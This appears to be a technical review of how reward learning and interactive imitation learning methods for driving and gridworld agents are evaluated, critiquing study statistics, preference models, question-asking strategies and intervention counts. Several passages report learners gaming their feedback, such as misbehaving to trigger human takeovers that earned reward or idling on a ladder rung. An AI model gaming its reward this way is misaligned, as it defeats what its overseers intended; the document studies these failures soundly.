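Trinh and colleagues compared the ratings with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the ratings together and checks whether the ranks in one group are higher than chance would explain. This test suits independent groups, with different people in each, but in this study the same people rated all three rules. The usual choice for this design is the Friedman test, which ranks each person's ratings only against that person's other ratings. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* explains that this removes the differences between participants.

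The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose all 11 participants gave the regret and validation policies the same rating and the convergence policy one point less, but some were more generous than others:

| Participants | Regret bound | Convergence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In this invented example, everyone agrees that the convergence policy is the worst. The Kruskal–Wallis test treats differences in how generously people rate as noise, so its result is not significant (p ≈ 0.10). The Friedman test gives p < 0.0001.

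Trinh and colleagues suggest that they may have missed a real difference because the rating scale was not standardised. If they mean that one person's 4 is another person's 3, the Friedman test would have reduced the problem considerably. They do not list the individual ratings, so we cannot tell whether it would have changed the result. The reduction in demonstrations probably holds, since ignoring the pairing usually makes a real difference harder to detect, and they still detected this one.

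Three of the six mean ratings also look wrong. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, pointed out that a mean of whole numbers can take only certain values. They checked 71 psychology articles and found at least one impossible mean in about half of them. Eleven whole-number ratings must add up to a whole number, so their mean has to be a whole number divided by 11. The nearest possible values are:

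| Reported mean | Nearest possible means with 11 ratings |
|---|---|
| 4.31 | 4.27 and 4.36 |
| 3.47 | 3.45 and 3.55 |
| 4.15 | 4.09 and 4.18 |

Missing ratings would not explain this, because no smaller number of whole-number ratings gives any of the three means either. The interface may have accepted decimals, some participants may have repeated a round, or someone may have mistyped a figure. If the true means are close to the printed ones, the discrepancies are small and don't change the order of the rules, but they make it unclear what went into each average.

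The figures after the ± signs are hard to interpret because Trinh and colleagues do not define them. They cannot all be standard deviations, because whole-number ratings with a mean of 4.31 have a standard deviation of at least 0.46, and the table lists 0.40. They cannot all be standard errors either, because eleven ratings between 1 and 5 have a standard error of at most 0.63, and the table lists 0.71 for convergence in driving.

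The order of the rounds may also have affected the results. Participants saw the learned policy at the end of each round, so by their third gridworld they had probably worked out something about how the learner generalises. If one rule tended to come late, participants would have been better teachers by the time they used it. Varying the order between participants would have prevented this, but Trinh and colleagues do not say whether they did so.

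### What the participants were judging

A rating question should measure only one idea, according to the literature that Schrum and colleagues reviewed. This one referred to an intended policy or an intended reward function, and Trinh and colleagues also describe participants as judging how well the policy fitted their demonstrations. These standards can lead to different ratings. If a policy copied a mistake that a participant made while teaching, the participant might rate it high when comparing it with their demonstrations and low when comparing it with the weights.

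It is doubtful that the weights reflect what anyone wanted. The example weights in the driving instructions are 1, 2 and 3 for the lanes from left to right, −10 for a collision and −5 for dirt. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, hitting a car lowers the total reward as much as driving through two patches of dirt or spending five moves in the left lane instead of the right. If the only choice were between one collision and three patches of dirt, the best policy under these weights would hit the car.

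Few drivers would want that, but they might not notice that they had asked for it. A participant who judged such a policy against the numbers would have to give it a 5, while one who judged it as driving would probably give it a 1, and the question as written allows both readings. Participants had just typed in the numbers, so they may well have leaned towards the first. If so, a high rating would be better evidence that the learner had recovered the weights than that the person wanted the policy.

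In the gridworld, a program generated the weights at random, and participants had to teach them to the learner. Their ratings therefore measure whether the policy carried out an assigned goal rather than one of their own. An advantage is that anyone can look up the right answer. However, the ratings provide no evidence about goals that people hold but have trouble expressing, which are the main reason for learning from demonstrations.

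Participants also had to judge the policy from a visual display of it. Trinh and colleagues observe, in the earlier version of the work, that people often find it hard to inspect a policy and tell whether it fits their intent. They might reasonably count the wrong actions on the map, which is a different measure from regret. In the small gridworld with two penalty cells, a hasty policy and a careful one can differ in as few as one of the nine ordinary cells. A participant might see that the hasty policy's map is almost entirely right and give it a 4, although a run from that one cell goes straight through both penalty cells. A participant might also give a low rating to a policy with several odd-looking actions that add almost no regret.

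### The comparison that is missing

The study produced 66 rated policies, one for each participant in each round. The researchers could have computed each policy's true regret because they knew the weights, which they had assigned in the gridworld and participants had typed in for driving. They must have used these weights to work out which demonstrations were suboptimal. But they do not report regret for any of the policies or relate it to the ratings.

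Comparing the two would have answered several questions, including whether the learner's bound still held when a person was teaching. Trinh and colleagues conclude that their method determined sufficiency accurately despite the noisy demonstrations, but in the user study only the ratings support this claim of accuracy. In simulation, they counted premature stops directly. They could have done the same in the user study by checking how many of the 22 policies taught under the regret rule had a normalised regret of 0.3 or less.

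Another question is whether people notice regret. If ratings fell steadily as regret rose, an evaluator could use either as a rough substitute for the other, at least in tasks as small as these. The exceptions would be more interesting. If a policy had low regret but a low rating, the weights may have left out something the participant cared about, or the participant may have misread the display. If a policy had high regret but a high rating, the participant may have overlooked a serious mistake, or the mistake may have mattered under the weights but not to the participant.

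With a limit of 0.3, a learner can stop correctly with a policy that has visible faults. A participant who gave that policy a 3 would not be contradicting the learner, because nobody had asked them whether the policy was good enough to use.

*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024) reports both a computed score and a rating for the same policies in a similar experiment. In it, 26 people taught a gridworld learner to reach two goals, giving five demonstrations at a time. After each set, one group watched five sample runs of the learned policy, including any failures. The other group saw no runs until the end. The computed score was the share of starting cells from which the learner reached a goal.

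Everyone who watched the runs brought the learner to 100%. In the other group, six people were still teaching when they reached the maximum of 10 sets, and four of those six never brought the learner to 100%. The two groups' scores differed significantly, but there was no significant difference in how satisfied they were with the learner's behaviour or how well they thought they had taught it.

Gu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Each participant experienced only one condition, so they had no other learner to compare theirs with. Also, 25 of the 26 participants eventually got the score above 80%, which may have been good enough to satisfy them. Both the ratings and the score are imperfect measures, however. Participants saw the score while they taught, so it may have influenced how satisfied they felt. The score also counted reaching either goal as a success, although the instructions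 were to prefer one of them whenever it was close enough. A learner could therefore score 100% while going to the wrong goal.

The experiment is still a reason to be cautious about the ratings Trinh and colleagues collected. People can give similar ratings to policies that differ measurably, so finding no significant difference in ratings is weak evidence that the policies were equally good.

### Why people needed fewer demonstrations than a program

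Under the regret rule, people needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teacher, even though the simulated teacher made no mistakes and 14% of the participants' demonstrations were suboptimal in the gridworld and 8% in driving. Trinh and colleagues think that people chose more informative states than the simulated teacher, which picked them at random. A person can go straight to the cell next to a penalty or the stretch of road behind another car.

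That is plausible, and it would also help explain why the convergence rule needed fewer demonstrations than the regret rule in simulation but about two or three times as many with people. An informative demonstration changes the policy, and every change restarts the convergence rule's count. Mistakes can restart it too. If 14% of demonstrations are mistaken and the mistakes are independent, more than a third of runs of three demonstrations contain at least one mistake.

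However, people do not reliably teach well without help. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, participants who saw no sample runs often repeated the same route or realised late that they could demonstrate the other goal. Help can make a much larger difference with robots that handle objects. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* reports a study of 20 novices in which robots taught by trained people succeeded at moving blocks 63 percentage points more often than those taught by untrained people.

 

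The simulations in *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) help explain the gap. Every simulated demonstration completed the task, yet variations in path, timing or angle of contact lowered the robot's success rate by an average of 70 percentage points. The participants in the gridworld and driving study may still have been good teachers, since choosing one action in one cell is far easier than guiding a robot arm, but nobody measured how informative their demonstrations were.

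The learner may sometimes have stopped too soon. In simulation, premature stops passed 5% at an error rate of about 20%. The participants' average error rates were lower, but an average of 14% could include individuals well above 20%. Human mistakes may also be more misleading than a program's. Someone who misremembers which colour is worst will make the same mistake repeatedly, and the learner will treat the repetition as strong evidence of a preference. Its uncertainty then shrinks around the wrong reward function, and it stops early. The high ratings make premature stopping unlikely in most rounds, but only the true regrets could show how often it happened.

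Some of the 14% may not have been mistakes. The gridworld instructions were to move quickly and avoid low-reward cells, but only the weights determined how long a detour was worth taking. A participant could follow the instructions, take a slightly too long detour, and so give a suboptimal demonstration. The percentage also counts trivial and disastrous losses equally. In driving, where participants had chosen the weights themselves, a suboptimal action could mean that they slipped, miscalculated, or had chosen weights that did not describe how they wanted to drive.

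Two more mundane explanations could account for part of the reduction in demonstrations. The researchers counted only distinct states demonstrated, so any repeat demonstrations of the same state would not have been included in the total. The weights people wrote for driving may also have been easier to learn than those in the simulations, for example because they penalized collisions much more than everything else.

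Trinh and colleagues propose comparing people's demonstrations with the most instructive ones possible. A simpler experiment would have the program give perfect demonstrations in the states that people chose, in the same order and with the same weights. If the learner stopped as early and with low regret, the choice of states would explain the smaller number of demonstrations. If it needed more demonstrations, the participants' mistakes had probably raised its confidence too soon.

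## What do human ratings add when the learner asks for comparisons?

Picking the better of two options is usually easier than demonstrating a task, but each answer gives the learner less information. Timing also matters, because every question interrupts someone. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) built a learner that asks while it is acting, and only if it predicts that the answer will improve its next move. They tested it with people and reported both ratings and measurements of the driving.

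### When a comparison is worth asking for

The learner begins with a library of reward functions, each a different mix of preferred lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. It has trained on all of them, so it can estimate the action values Q(s, a) under each one. It keeps a probability for each reward function and uses the Boltzmann model to update the probabilities after each answer. If it acts without asking, it takes the action with the highest average Q.

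The expected value of information (EVOI) is the amount by which the learner expects an answer to improve the action it takes:

EVOI(a₁, a₂) = Σᵢ P(person picks aᵢ) · maxₐ E[Q(s, a) | person picks aᵢ] − maxₐ E[Q(s, a)]

For each possible answer, the learner works out what it would do next and how good that would be. It averages these values according to how likely each answer is, then subtracts the value of acting now. (The formula printed in the paper picks the best action separately for each reward function before averaging, which would make every question worth exactly zero. The accompanying text describes the version above.)

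In one of the paper's examples, the learner's car is stuck behind a slower one and cannot move further left. It can slow down, or move right and try to overtake. Suppose the person is equally likely to be hurried or cautious, with these invented values:

| | Overtake | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried person | 10 | 6 |
| Cautious person | 2 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 7 |

If the learner doesn't ask, it slows down and gets 7 on average. If it asks and the person always answers correctly, it gets 10 half the time and 8 the other half, for an average of 9, so the question is worth 2. If the person picks the wrong action 10% of the time, the average falls to 8.5 and the question is worth 1.5.

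The learner asks the question with the highest expected value of information (EVOI), provided that value exceeds a threshold the designer sets. If there were no room on the right, both kinds of person would want to slow down, so the question would have no value, no matter how little the learner knew about the person.

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the learner will know the person's preferences perfectly after the current move, which is too optimistic, and that the learner will never ask another question, which is too pessimistic. Myers and colleagues suggest that these errors may partly cancel, but have not proved it.

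### Twenty-two people in a simulated car

Participants stated their preferred lane, their preferred speed (between 20 and 30 metres per second) and which of the two mattered more. They then answered questions over five runs with each of three learners, in random order and without knowing which was which. One learner used EVOI. The uncertainty learner asked when its estimate of its best action's value was uncertain, and the random learner asked with a fixed probability. The uncertainty and random learners both asked about the two actions with the highest average Q.

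After each learner, participants rated how much they agreed with five statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

| Measure | EVOI | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked at important points (rating) | 5.32 ± 0.26 | 4.00 ± 0.42 | 4.23 ± 0.30 |
| Offered reasonable options (rating) | 4.95 ± 0.23 | 4.82 ± 0.36 | 3.41 ± 0.31 |
| Asked intelligent questions (rating) | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 4.27 ± 0.42 | 3.55 ± 0.33 |
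| Adapted to my preferences (rating) | 5.32 ± 0.19 | 5.05 ± 0.39 | 4.23 ± 0.32 |
| Drove as I wanted (rating) | 5.36 ± 0.20 | 4.73 ± 0.41 | 4.32 ± 0.36 |
| Difference from preferred speed (%) | 7.94 ± 0.68 | 14.7 ± 2.2 | 11.3 ± 1.6 |
| Share of time in preferred lane | 0.56 ± 0.10 | 0.51 ± 0.08 | 0.47 ± 0.05 |
| Questions asked | 8.24 ± 0.40 | 10.33 ± 0.31 | 8.81 ± 0.33 |
| Repeated questions | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 8.51 ± 0.29 | 1.03 ± 0.10 |

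The EVOI learner did best on every measure, and all its ratings were significantly higher than the random learner's. Only its rating for asking at important points was significantly higher than the uncertainty learner's. The two ratings of the driving itself did not differ significantly between these two learners, although the uncertainty learner missed the preferred speed by almost twice as much as the EVOI learner.

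The ratings and measurements conflict for the other two learners. The uncertainty learner kept less closely to the preferred speed than the random learner (14.7 versus 11.3), but participants rated it higher for driving as they wanted (4.73 versus 4.32).

This is weak evidence of a real conflict. If the groups were independent, the ratings would differ by about 0.75 standard errors and the speeds by about 1.25, so chance could easily explain either gap. The same people used both learners, so a paired test might give a different result, but Myers and colleagues do not report one for these two learners. The lane measure also agrees with the ratings, slightly favouring the uncertainty learner.

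If the conflict is real, it is probably because the two figures describe different people. Traffic often forces a choice between speed and lane, so the speed figure covers only participants who put speed first, whereas the ratings cover everyone. The speed measure is also crude, since a car that alternates between 20 and 30 metres per second scores perfectly for someone who wants a steady 25. And a person who wrote down a preferred speed of 30 before the experiment may have been happy with 26 in heavy traffic.

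The questions may have influenced how participants rated the driving. Participants thought the uncertainty learner offered much more reasonable options than the random one, and they may have given it credit for that when rating its driving. Most of its questions repeated the previous one, which sounds irritating, but answering the same question repeatedly is also fairly close to steering, so participants may have felt that the car was doing what they told it.

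Myers and colleagues also ran gridworld tests, in which the learner had to reach an unknown goal among walls and lava. A program answered the questions, so the tests produced scores but no human ratings. EVOI generally scored highest for a given number of questions, and the uncertainty learner did much worse than the random one. Myers and colleagues think this is because every goal was reachable, so the values of actions were similar whichever goal was correct. The learner's uncertainty about value therefore had little to do with whether it faced an important decision. It could get stuck in a state where it needed to ask but never would, whereas a random learner asks eventually.

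### Judging the questions instead of the behaviour

Three of the five statements in the driving study were about the questions. Ratings of the questions can show whether people find a learner tolerable to teach, but they may be weak evidence of what it has learned. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people answered comparisons about a simulated robot arm carrying coffee. The four conditions varied whether the learner disregarded what earlier demonstrations implied about a feature the teacher had neglected, and whether it told participants which feature to focus on. Each change greatly improved the learned reward function (p < 0.001), and the two together helped most.

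Participants' rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly (p = 0.231). The condition with the worst average rank included one of the improvements. Its learner disregarded the misleading demonstrations but gave no explanation. This ranking is compatible with the improvement because participants were ranking the experience of answering questions. They could notice an explanation, which made the comparisons easier and reduced their workload, but they couldn't see what the learner assumed about earlier demonstrations. Some also disliked being told to focus on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

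### Choosing between two learned drivers

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, tried to learn more from each comparison by also asking people which feature was most responsible for their choice between two driving trajectories. The researchers assumed that people tend to name the feature that accounts for most of the difference in reward. A feature's contribution to that difference depends on its weight and on how much the trajectories differ in it. The seven features included speed, distance to other cars and distance from the centre of the lane.

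In simulation, these richer questions improved all four measures of learning, including regret. All four measures require the true reward function, which is unknown for real people, so Basu and colleagues asked participants to judge the results instead. Ten participants each answered 20 plain comparison questions and 20 richer ones, and the learner fitted a separate reward function to each set of answers. In each of ten test environments, participants then saw the best trajectory under each reward function and chose the one they preferred.

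Participants chose the trajectory from the richer questions 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher on all four statements, including whether it matched what they wanted and whether they would like to ride in the car. The ratings were a sensible addition because participants in a forced choice have to pick one option even when both are bad.

Testing in new environments matters because a reward function can reproduce every answer a person gave and still be badly wrong. If none of the questions involved a nearby car, the weight on distance to other cars could be almost anything, and nobody would notice until the learner drove near other cars. The hasty policy in the gridworld with two penalty cells looks faultless from column 4 for the same reason. Replaying the training scenes would mostly check whether the learner had fitted the answers.

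The 74% comes from 100 choices made by only ten people, and each person's ten choices all concern the same pair of reward functions. It is therefore weaker evidence about drivers in general than 100 independent choices would be. The richer method also collected up to twice as many answers, so the study shows a benefit per question but not necessarily per minute of the person's time.

A small pilot suggested that people compare trajectories more reliably when they also have to name a feature. The best-fitting β for their comparisons was 5.65, against 1.6 for plain comparisons. At these values, a person would choose the better of two trajectories one point apart 99.6% of the time instead of 83%. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the method that asks for a feature may have picked easier pairs, because it favours trajectories that differ in only a few features.

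In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), ten people each answered 150 comparisons but were not asked to judge the finished driving. The researchers judged that 70 comparisons were enough for safe and sensible driving. The learned weights were unusual for two participants. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The second saw some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. A learner that takes the second person's answers at face value will infer that they tolerate crashes, though they may not have thought they were seeing one.

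### What people mean by a comparison

Even when a person sees exactly what happened in two short trajectory segments, the learner has to guess why they preferred one to the other. Most methods assume that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, the total reward collected within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where each segment starts and ends. In their example, one car is speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because it has lost nothing yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

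Knox and colleagues propose that people compare the regret of each segment, meaning how much value its moves lose compared with the best possible ones. When moves have no random effects,

regret of a segment = value of its start − (reward collected + value of its end)

In the gridworld, each ordinary move loses 1 point. One path from A3 goes right and then down to the goal, and another goes left twice to A1. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose each path 50% of the time. The first path has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because A3 is worth −2 and the path loses 2 points and ends in a cell worth −4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will choose the path to the goal 98% of the time.

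Knox and colleagues tested which model better fits real choices by teaching people a gridworld in which a delivery van has to reach its destination without hitting a sheep. After removing participants who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They scored each model by its average prediction loss, where lower is better. Always predicting 50% scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual choices well. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to people's actual choices was about 54% under partial return and 57% under regret.

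The choice of model affected the learned policies more when there were few comparisons. Both models led to near-optimal policies with about 180 or more comparisons, but with roughly 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the partial return model, and without that batch its policies were worse than random.

More data cannot always correct the partial return model's errors. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move does not change which of two equally long segments has the higher total, so comparisons of such segments cannot reveal that amount. If each move in the gridworld gained 1 point instead of losing 1, the model would predict the same choices, but the best policy would be to avoid the goal for ever. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons made according to regret are enough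 to recover the best policies. But their model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful in unfamiliar tasks.

Later work has not settled on one model. *SP3O* (2026) proposes one that lies between the two and requires people to know less about how the environment works than the regret model does. Adding realism can also make learning worse. In simulations by Basu and colleagues, letting people answer "I don't know" to the feature question improved learning, but learning became much worse when the learner took those answers into account in choosing its questions.

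### The wording of the question

How people are asked to compare segments also affects what their comparisons express. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) returned to the delivery gridworld and tried to change how people compared segments without changing the reward function. When the researchers displayed each segment's partial return or regret, people's choices became more consistent with whichever measure was shown, although nobody had told them to use it.

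Changing the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards partial return, compared with asking "Which path do you prefer?". Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly. One reason may be that people's choices were already close to the regret model. In another experiment, people without special training followed the regret model more closely than people trained to use partial return followed the partial return model.

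The same people comparing the same two policies could therefore choose different winners depending on whether the evaluator asks about outcomes or decisions.

### What happens when the model is wrong

A driver who wants to pass a lorry may keep preferring segments that end in the overtaking lane. A learner that assumes preferences reflect partial return may infer that being in that lane is rewarding, and stay there long after the lorry has gone.

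*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which treating people's preferences as reward leads to the worst possible result. The learner has to pass through an unpleasant state, where it loses 1 point per step, to reach a goal worth many points. It then faces a long wait before it can try again. People prefer moves into the unpleasant state because it leads to the goal. A learner that treats this preference as reward stays in the unpleasant state forever and averages −1 point per step. If the goal is worth 20 points and the chance of leaving the waiting state is 1 in 15 per step, the best policy averages about 1.1 points per step.

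Marklund and colleagues describe a similar real case. A program that learned the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback climbed the ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

A learner with the wrong model of how people choose can still learn a correct policy. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a learner that treats regret-based choices as evidence about reward. According to Marklund and colleagues, the learner's best policy is correct if it recovers the regret of every action exactly, but approximate estimates led to poor results in tasks that end at a goal.

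The same error can spoil an evaluation that treats people's comparisons as the correct answers. Suppose an evaluator scores reward functions by how well they predict people's choices, assuming partial return. In the gridworld, nearly everyone chooses the path from A3 to the goal over the path from A3 to A1. The true reward function gives both paths −2, so it predicts that people will choose each equally often. Now consider a false reward function that gives 5 points for reaching the goal, 4 for entering A4, 3 for A3, 2 for A2 and 1 for A1. It gives the paths 9 and 3 points, so it predicts the choice almost perfectly. The evaluator would prefer the false reward function, even though a learner that followed it would move back and forth between A3 and A4 forever to avoid reaching the goal, which ends the run.

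Simulated people cannot reveal this problem if they follow the same model that the learner assumes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore compares whole trajectories instead of simulating choices between short segments by partial return. Knox and colleagues show that the two models agree when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. However, comparing whole trajectories makes it harder for the learner to identify which moves led to the preference.

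When chance affects the result, comparisons of outcomes and comparisons of decisions can still disagree, even for complete runs. Someone comparing outcomes prefers buying a winning lottery ticket to buying none, while someone comparing decisions may prefer not buying one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of comparison, because a learner could use comparisons of outcomes to find out what people want and comparisons of decisions to find out which risks are worth taking.

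## Does a falling number of interventions show that the policy matches the person's intent?

A supervisor who keeps taking over is evidently unhappy with the policy's behaviour, so a fall in takeovers can mean that the policy is closer to what the supervisor wants. It can also have other causes, and in some methods the designer more or less sets the number of takeovers in advance. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) treats a lack of intervention as a sign that the learner's behaviour agrees with human preferences. Counting interventions also takes almost no extra work, since someone has to supervise the training anyway.

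### Who decides when control passes

In *HG-DAgger* (HG stands for "human-gated"), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the person decide when to take control. A driver watched a car weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, took over when its state seemed unsafe, steered it back and returned control to the learner.

Kelly and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence for counting interventions. In the last round of training they collected fewer corrections than planned, because the learner was staying out of unsafe states by itself. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the finished policy drove alone without hitting anything or leaving the road. A DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and a behaviour cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. They warn that the road test was too short to be conclusive.

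They also used the timing of the takeovers to find where the policy was weak, which a count of takeovers cannot show. At each takeover, they recorded how much an ensemble of neural networks disagreed about what to do, then averaged the most recent quarter of these values to set a threshold. In simulation, the finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from states above the threshold as from states below it.

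Watching a robot continuously is tiring, and nobody can do it for a whole fleet. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) therefore has the learner request help in novel or risky states. A state is novel if several versions of the learner's policy disagree about the action, and risky if the learner is unlikely to reach the goal from there. The person chooses a budget, such as requests in 1% of steps, and the learner sets its thresholds to match.

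*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents AIM, a method meant to make the learner request help when a person would have stepped in. AIM fits a score that is −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the learner's own action if the two differ by more than a set tolerance. The learner requests help when its next action scores above the 95th percentile of the scores in states from its own driving.

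If the learner decides when to ask for help, the number of interventions depends heavily on its threshold for asking. Halving ThriftyDAgger's intervention budget would roughly halve the requests without improving the policy.

### What the learner takes from a takeover

HG-DAgger trains only on the original demonstrations and the person's actions during takeovers. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that discarding the learner's own steps can change its behaviour so much that it starts making new mistakes. Their method, intervention weighted regression (IWR), keeps the learner's steps as well as the takeovers and draws equal numbers of examples from each, so each takeover example counts for more when takeovers are rare.

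In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained the learner to avoid takeovers. Their method, HACO, penalises the learner at the first step of each takeover, and the penalty grows with the angle between the learner's action and the person's.

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which Peng and colleagues first presented in 2023, uses simpler labels. Suppose the learner is about to drive straight into a traffic cone and the person steers left. PVP gives the person's action a value of +1 and the overruled action a value of −1, by minimising

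(Q(s, person's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, learner's action) + 1)²

The values then spread to unlabelled steps. Each action should be worth the discount factor γ times the highest action value in the next state. For example, if γ = 0.99 and the best action in the next state is worth 1, the current action is worth 0.99. The learner picks the action with the highest value.

These values, which Peng and colleagues call "proxy values", replace the reward during training. They are not a proxy metric in the sense used here, because the paper evaluates the finished policies by other means, such as success rate. If the person steers badly during a takeover, the bad action still gets +1.

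Peng and colleagues tried a more obvious method, rewarding the learner with +1 whenever the person was in control, but the policy learned nothing useful. The learner could collect the reward by repeatedly misbehaving until the person took over.

### Success rates and ratings side by side

Peng and colleagues compared the four methods in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates its own roads and traffic. People trained the policies in 50 scenes, and the policies then drove alone in 50 others. Participants also rated each method from 1 to 5 on performance, compliance and stress. Performance meant that the policy learned fast and solved the task, and compliance meant that it did what the participant intended. A high stress score meant that training was relaxing.

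| Method | Share of training steps with the person in control | Success rate alone | Performance | Compliance | Stress (5 = relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 0.76 | 0.045 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| HACO | 0.48 | 0.139 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| IWR | 0.79 | 0.465 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| PVP | 0.37 | 0.857 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

Performance ratings put the methods in the same order as success rates. Compliance ratings do too, except that they don't distinguish HG-DAgger from HACO. The intervention rate gives a different order. The person intervened in the largest share of steps with IWR, yet its policy succeeded more than three times as often as HACO's, and people rated it higher on every question.

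Part of the explanation may be that the intervention rate covers all of training. A learner that needs constant help at first and little at the end can have the same overall rate as one that never improves. The number of takeovers in the last few runs would be better evidence about the finished policy.

The agreement between ratings and success is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. Only five people took part, all students with driving licences and experience of video games. They knew how the simulator computed success, so their performance ratings were not independent of it. The questionnaire also described good performance and good compliance using the example of rarely having to take over, so the ratings are a poor independent check on intervention counts.

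It is also unclear which driving the participants rated. They used several simulators and control devices, in random order, but Peng and colleagues report only one set of ratings per method. Five of the twelve means, including 3.3 and 3.7, cannot be averages of five whole-number ratings, so participants may have rated each method several times, with the results pooled across tasks. The ranking of methods by success rate depends on the simulator (in CARLA, HG-DAgger had a higher rate than HACO, 0.47 against 0.40), so pooled ratings could not be compared with a single ranking.

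The success rates are uncertain too. For MetaDrive, Peng and colleagues report the spread over repeated runs for PVP but not for the other three methods. In their tests, HACO's success rate was 0.139 with a keyboard, 0.355 with a steering wheel and zero with a gamepad. Li and colleagues had reported 0.83 for HACO with a steering wheel.

Peng and colleagues measured stress separately because a learner's performance doesn't determine how tiring it is to train. A learner that performs well can still exhaust its trainer with sudden movements. In their study, HACO got a higher performance rating than HG-DAgger but was more stressful, and IWR was almost as relaxing as PVP although it succeeded about half as often. Stress could also distort the intervention count, since a tired supervisor may react late or let mistakes pass.

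### How takeovers can fall without a better policy

Peng and colleagues also tested versions of PVP with parts removed. In two comparisons, an evaluator who looked only at human effort would have picked the worse policy. In MetaDrive, removing the step that spreads values to unlabelled actions lowered the share of steps under human control from 0.37 to 0.34, but it also lowered the success rate from 0.857 to 0.220. In CARLA, the full method used 6,600 steps of human control and succeeded 73% of the time, while a version that no longer drew equally from the person's and the learner's data used 2,800 steps and succeeded 33% of the time.

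The risk is greater when the learner is trained to avoid takeovers. In HACO's tests, the takeover rate fell steadily during training and the policy drove well. But when Li and colleagues replaced the graded penalty with a fixed one, the car learned to stay at its starting point. They suggest that people often react late, so the penalty can apply to an action that was already correcting the mistake. With no penalty, the car learned to rely on the person to take over and drove straight for the edge of the road.

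The HACO policy was successful, but it learned to drive slowly and give way too often at junctions because its human supervisors tended to intervene by slowing the car down. A supervisor might never intervene with this policy and still not want to ride in a car that drives this way.

In experiments by Spencer and colleagues on a small real car, HG-DAgger learned to take a corner without collisions from 223 samples of human control, while their method needed 311. But HG-DAgger's policy steered about 60% more jerkily than theirs, and nearly twice as jerkily as the human driver. It had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, because those were the moments when the person was driving.

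The number of interventions also depends on how readily the supervisor steps in. Spencer and colleagues simulated supervisors with different thresholds for intervening. The most tolerant one almost never intervened, so the learner received hardly any corrections and failed to learn.

### A bound on violations of intent

Peng and colleagues derive a limit on how often the car does something the person doesn't want while the two share control. It depends on three quantities:

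- ψ is the share of steps in which the person intervenes.
- ε is the highest probability that the person's own action is one they would not want.
- κ is the highest probability that, at a given step, the learner does something unwanted and the person lets it happen.

At any step, either the learner or the person is in control. Unwanted actions by the learner that go uncorrected add at most κ to the probability of a violation. The person is in control for a share ψ of steps and gets at most a share ε of those wrong, which adds at most εψ. Weighting later steps by the discount factor γ and adding them up gives

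discounted violations ≤ (κ + εψ) · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

With κ = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 100 steps. If the person intervenes in 10% of steps, the bound is (0.01 + 0.002) / 0.01 = 1.2 violations. If interventions fall to zero and nothing else changes, the bound is still 1.0. Most of the bound comes from missed errors, which the intervention rate does not measure.

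In practice κ and ψ are linked, because both depend on how often the learner errs and how many of its errors the person catches. Suppose that the learner errs in 11% of steps, the person catches all but one in eleven of these errors, and each takeover lasts one step. Interventions could then fall to zero in two very different ways:

| Situation | Learner's errors | Interventions (ψ) | Missed errors (κ) | Bound |
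|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 11% | 10% | 1% | 1.2 |
| The learner improves | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1.0 |
| The person stops paying attention | 11% | 0% | 11% | 11 |

To tell the last two apart, an evaluator would have to estimate κ, for instance by asking a second person to review the recordings for errors the supervisor let pass.

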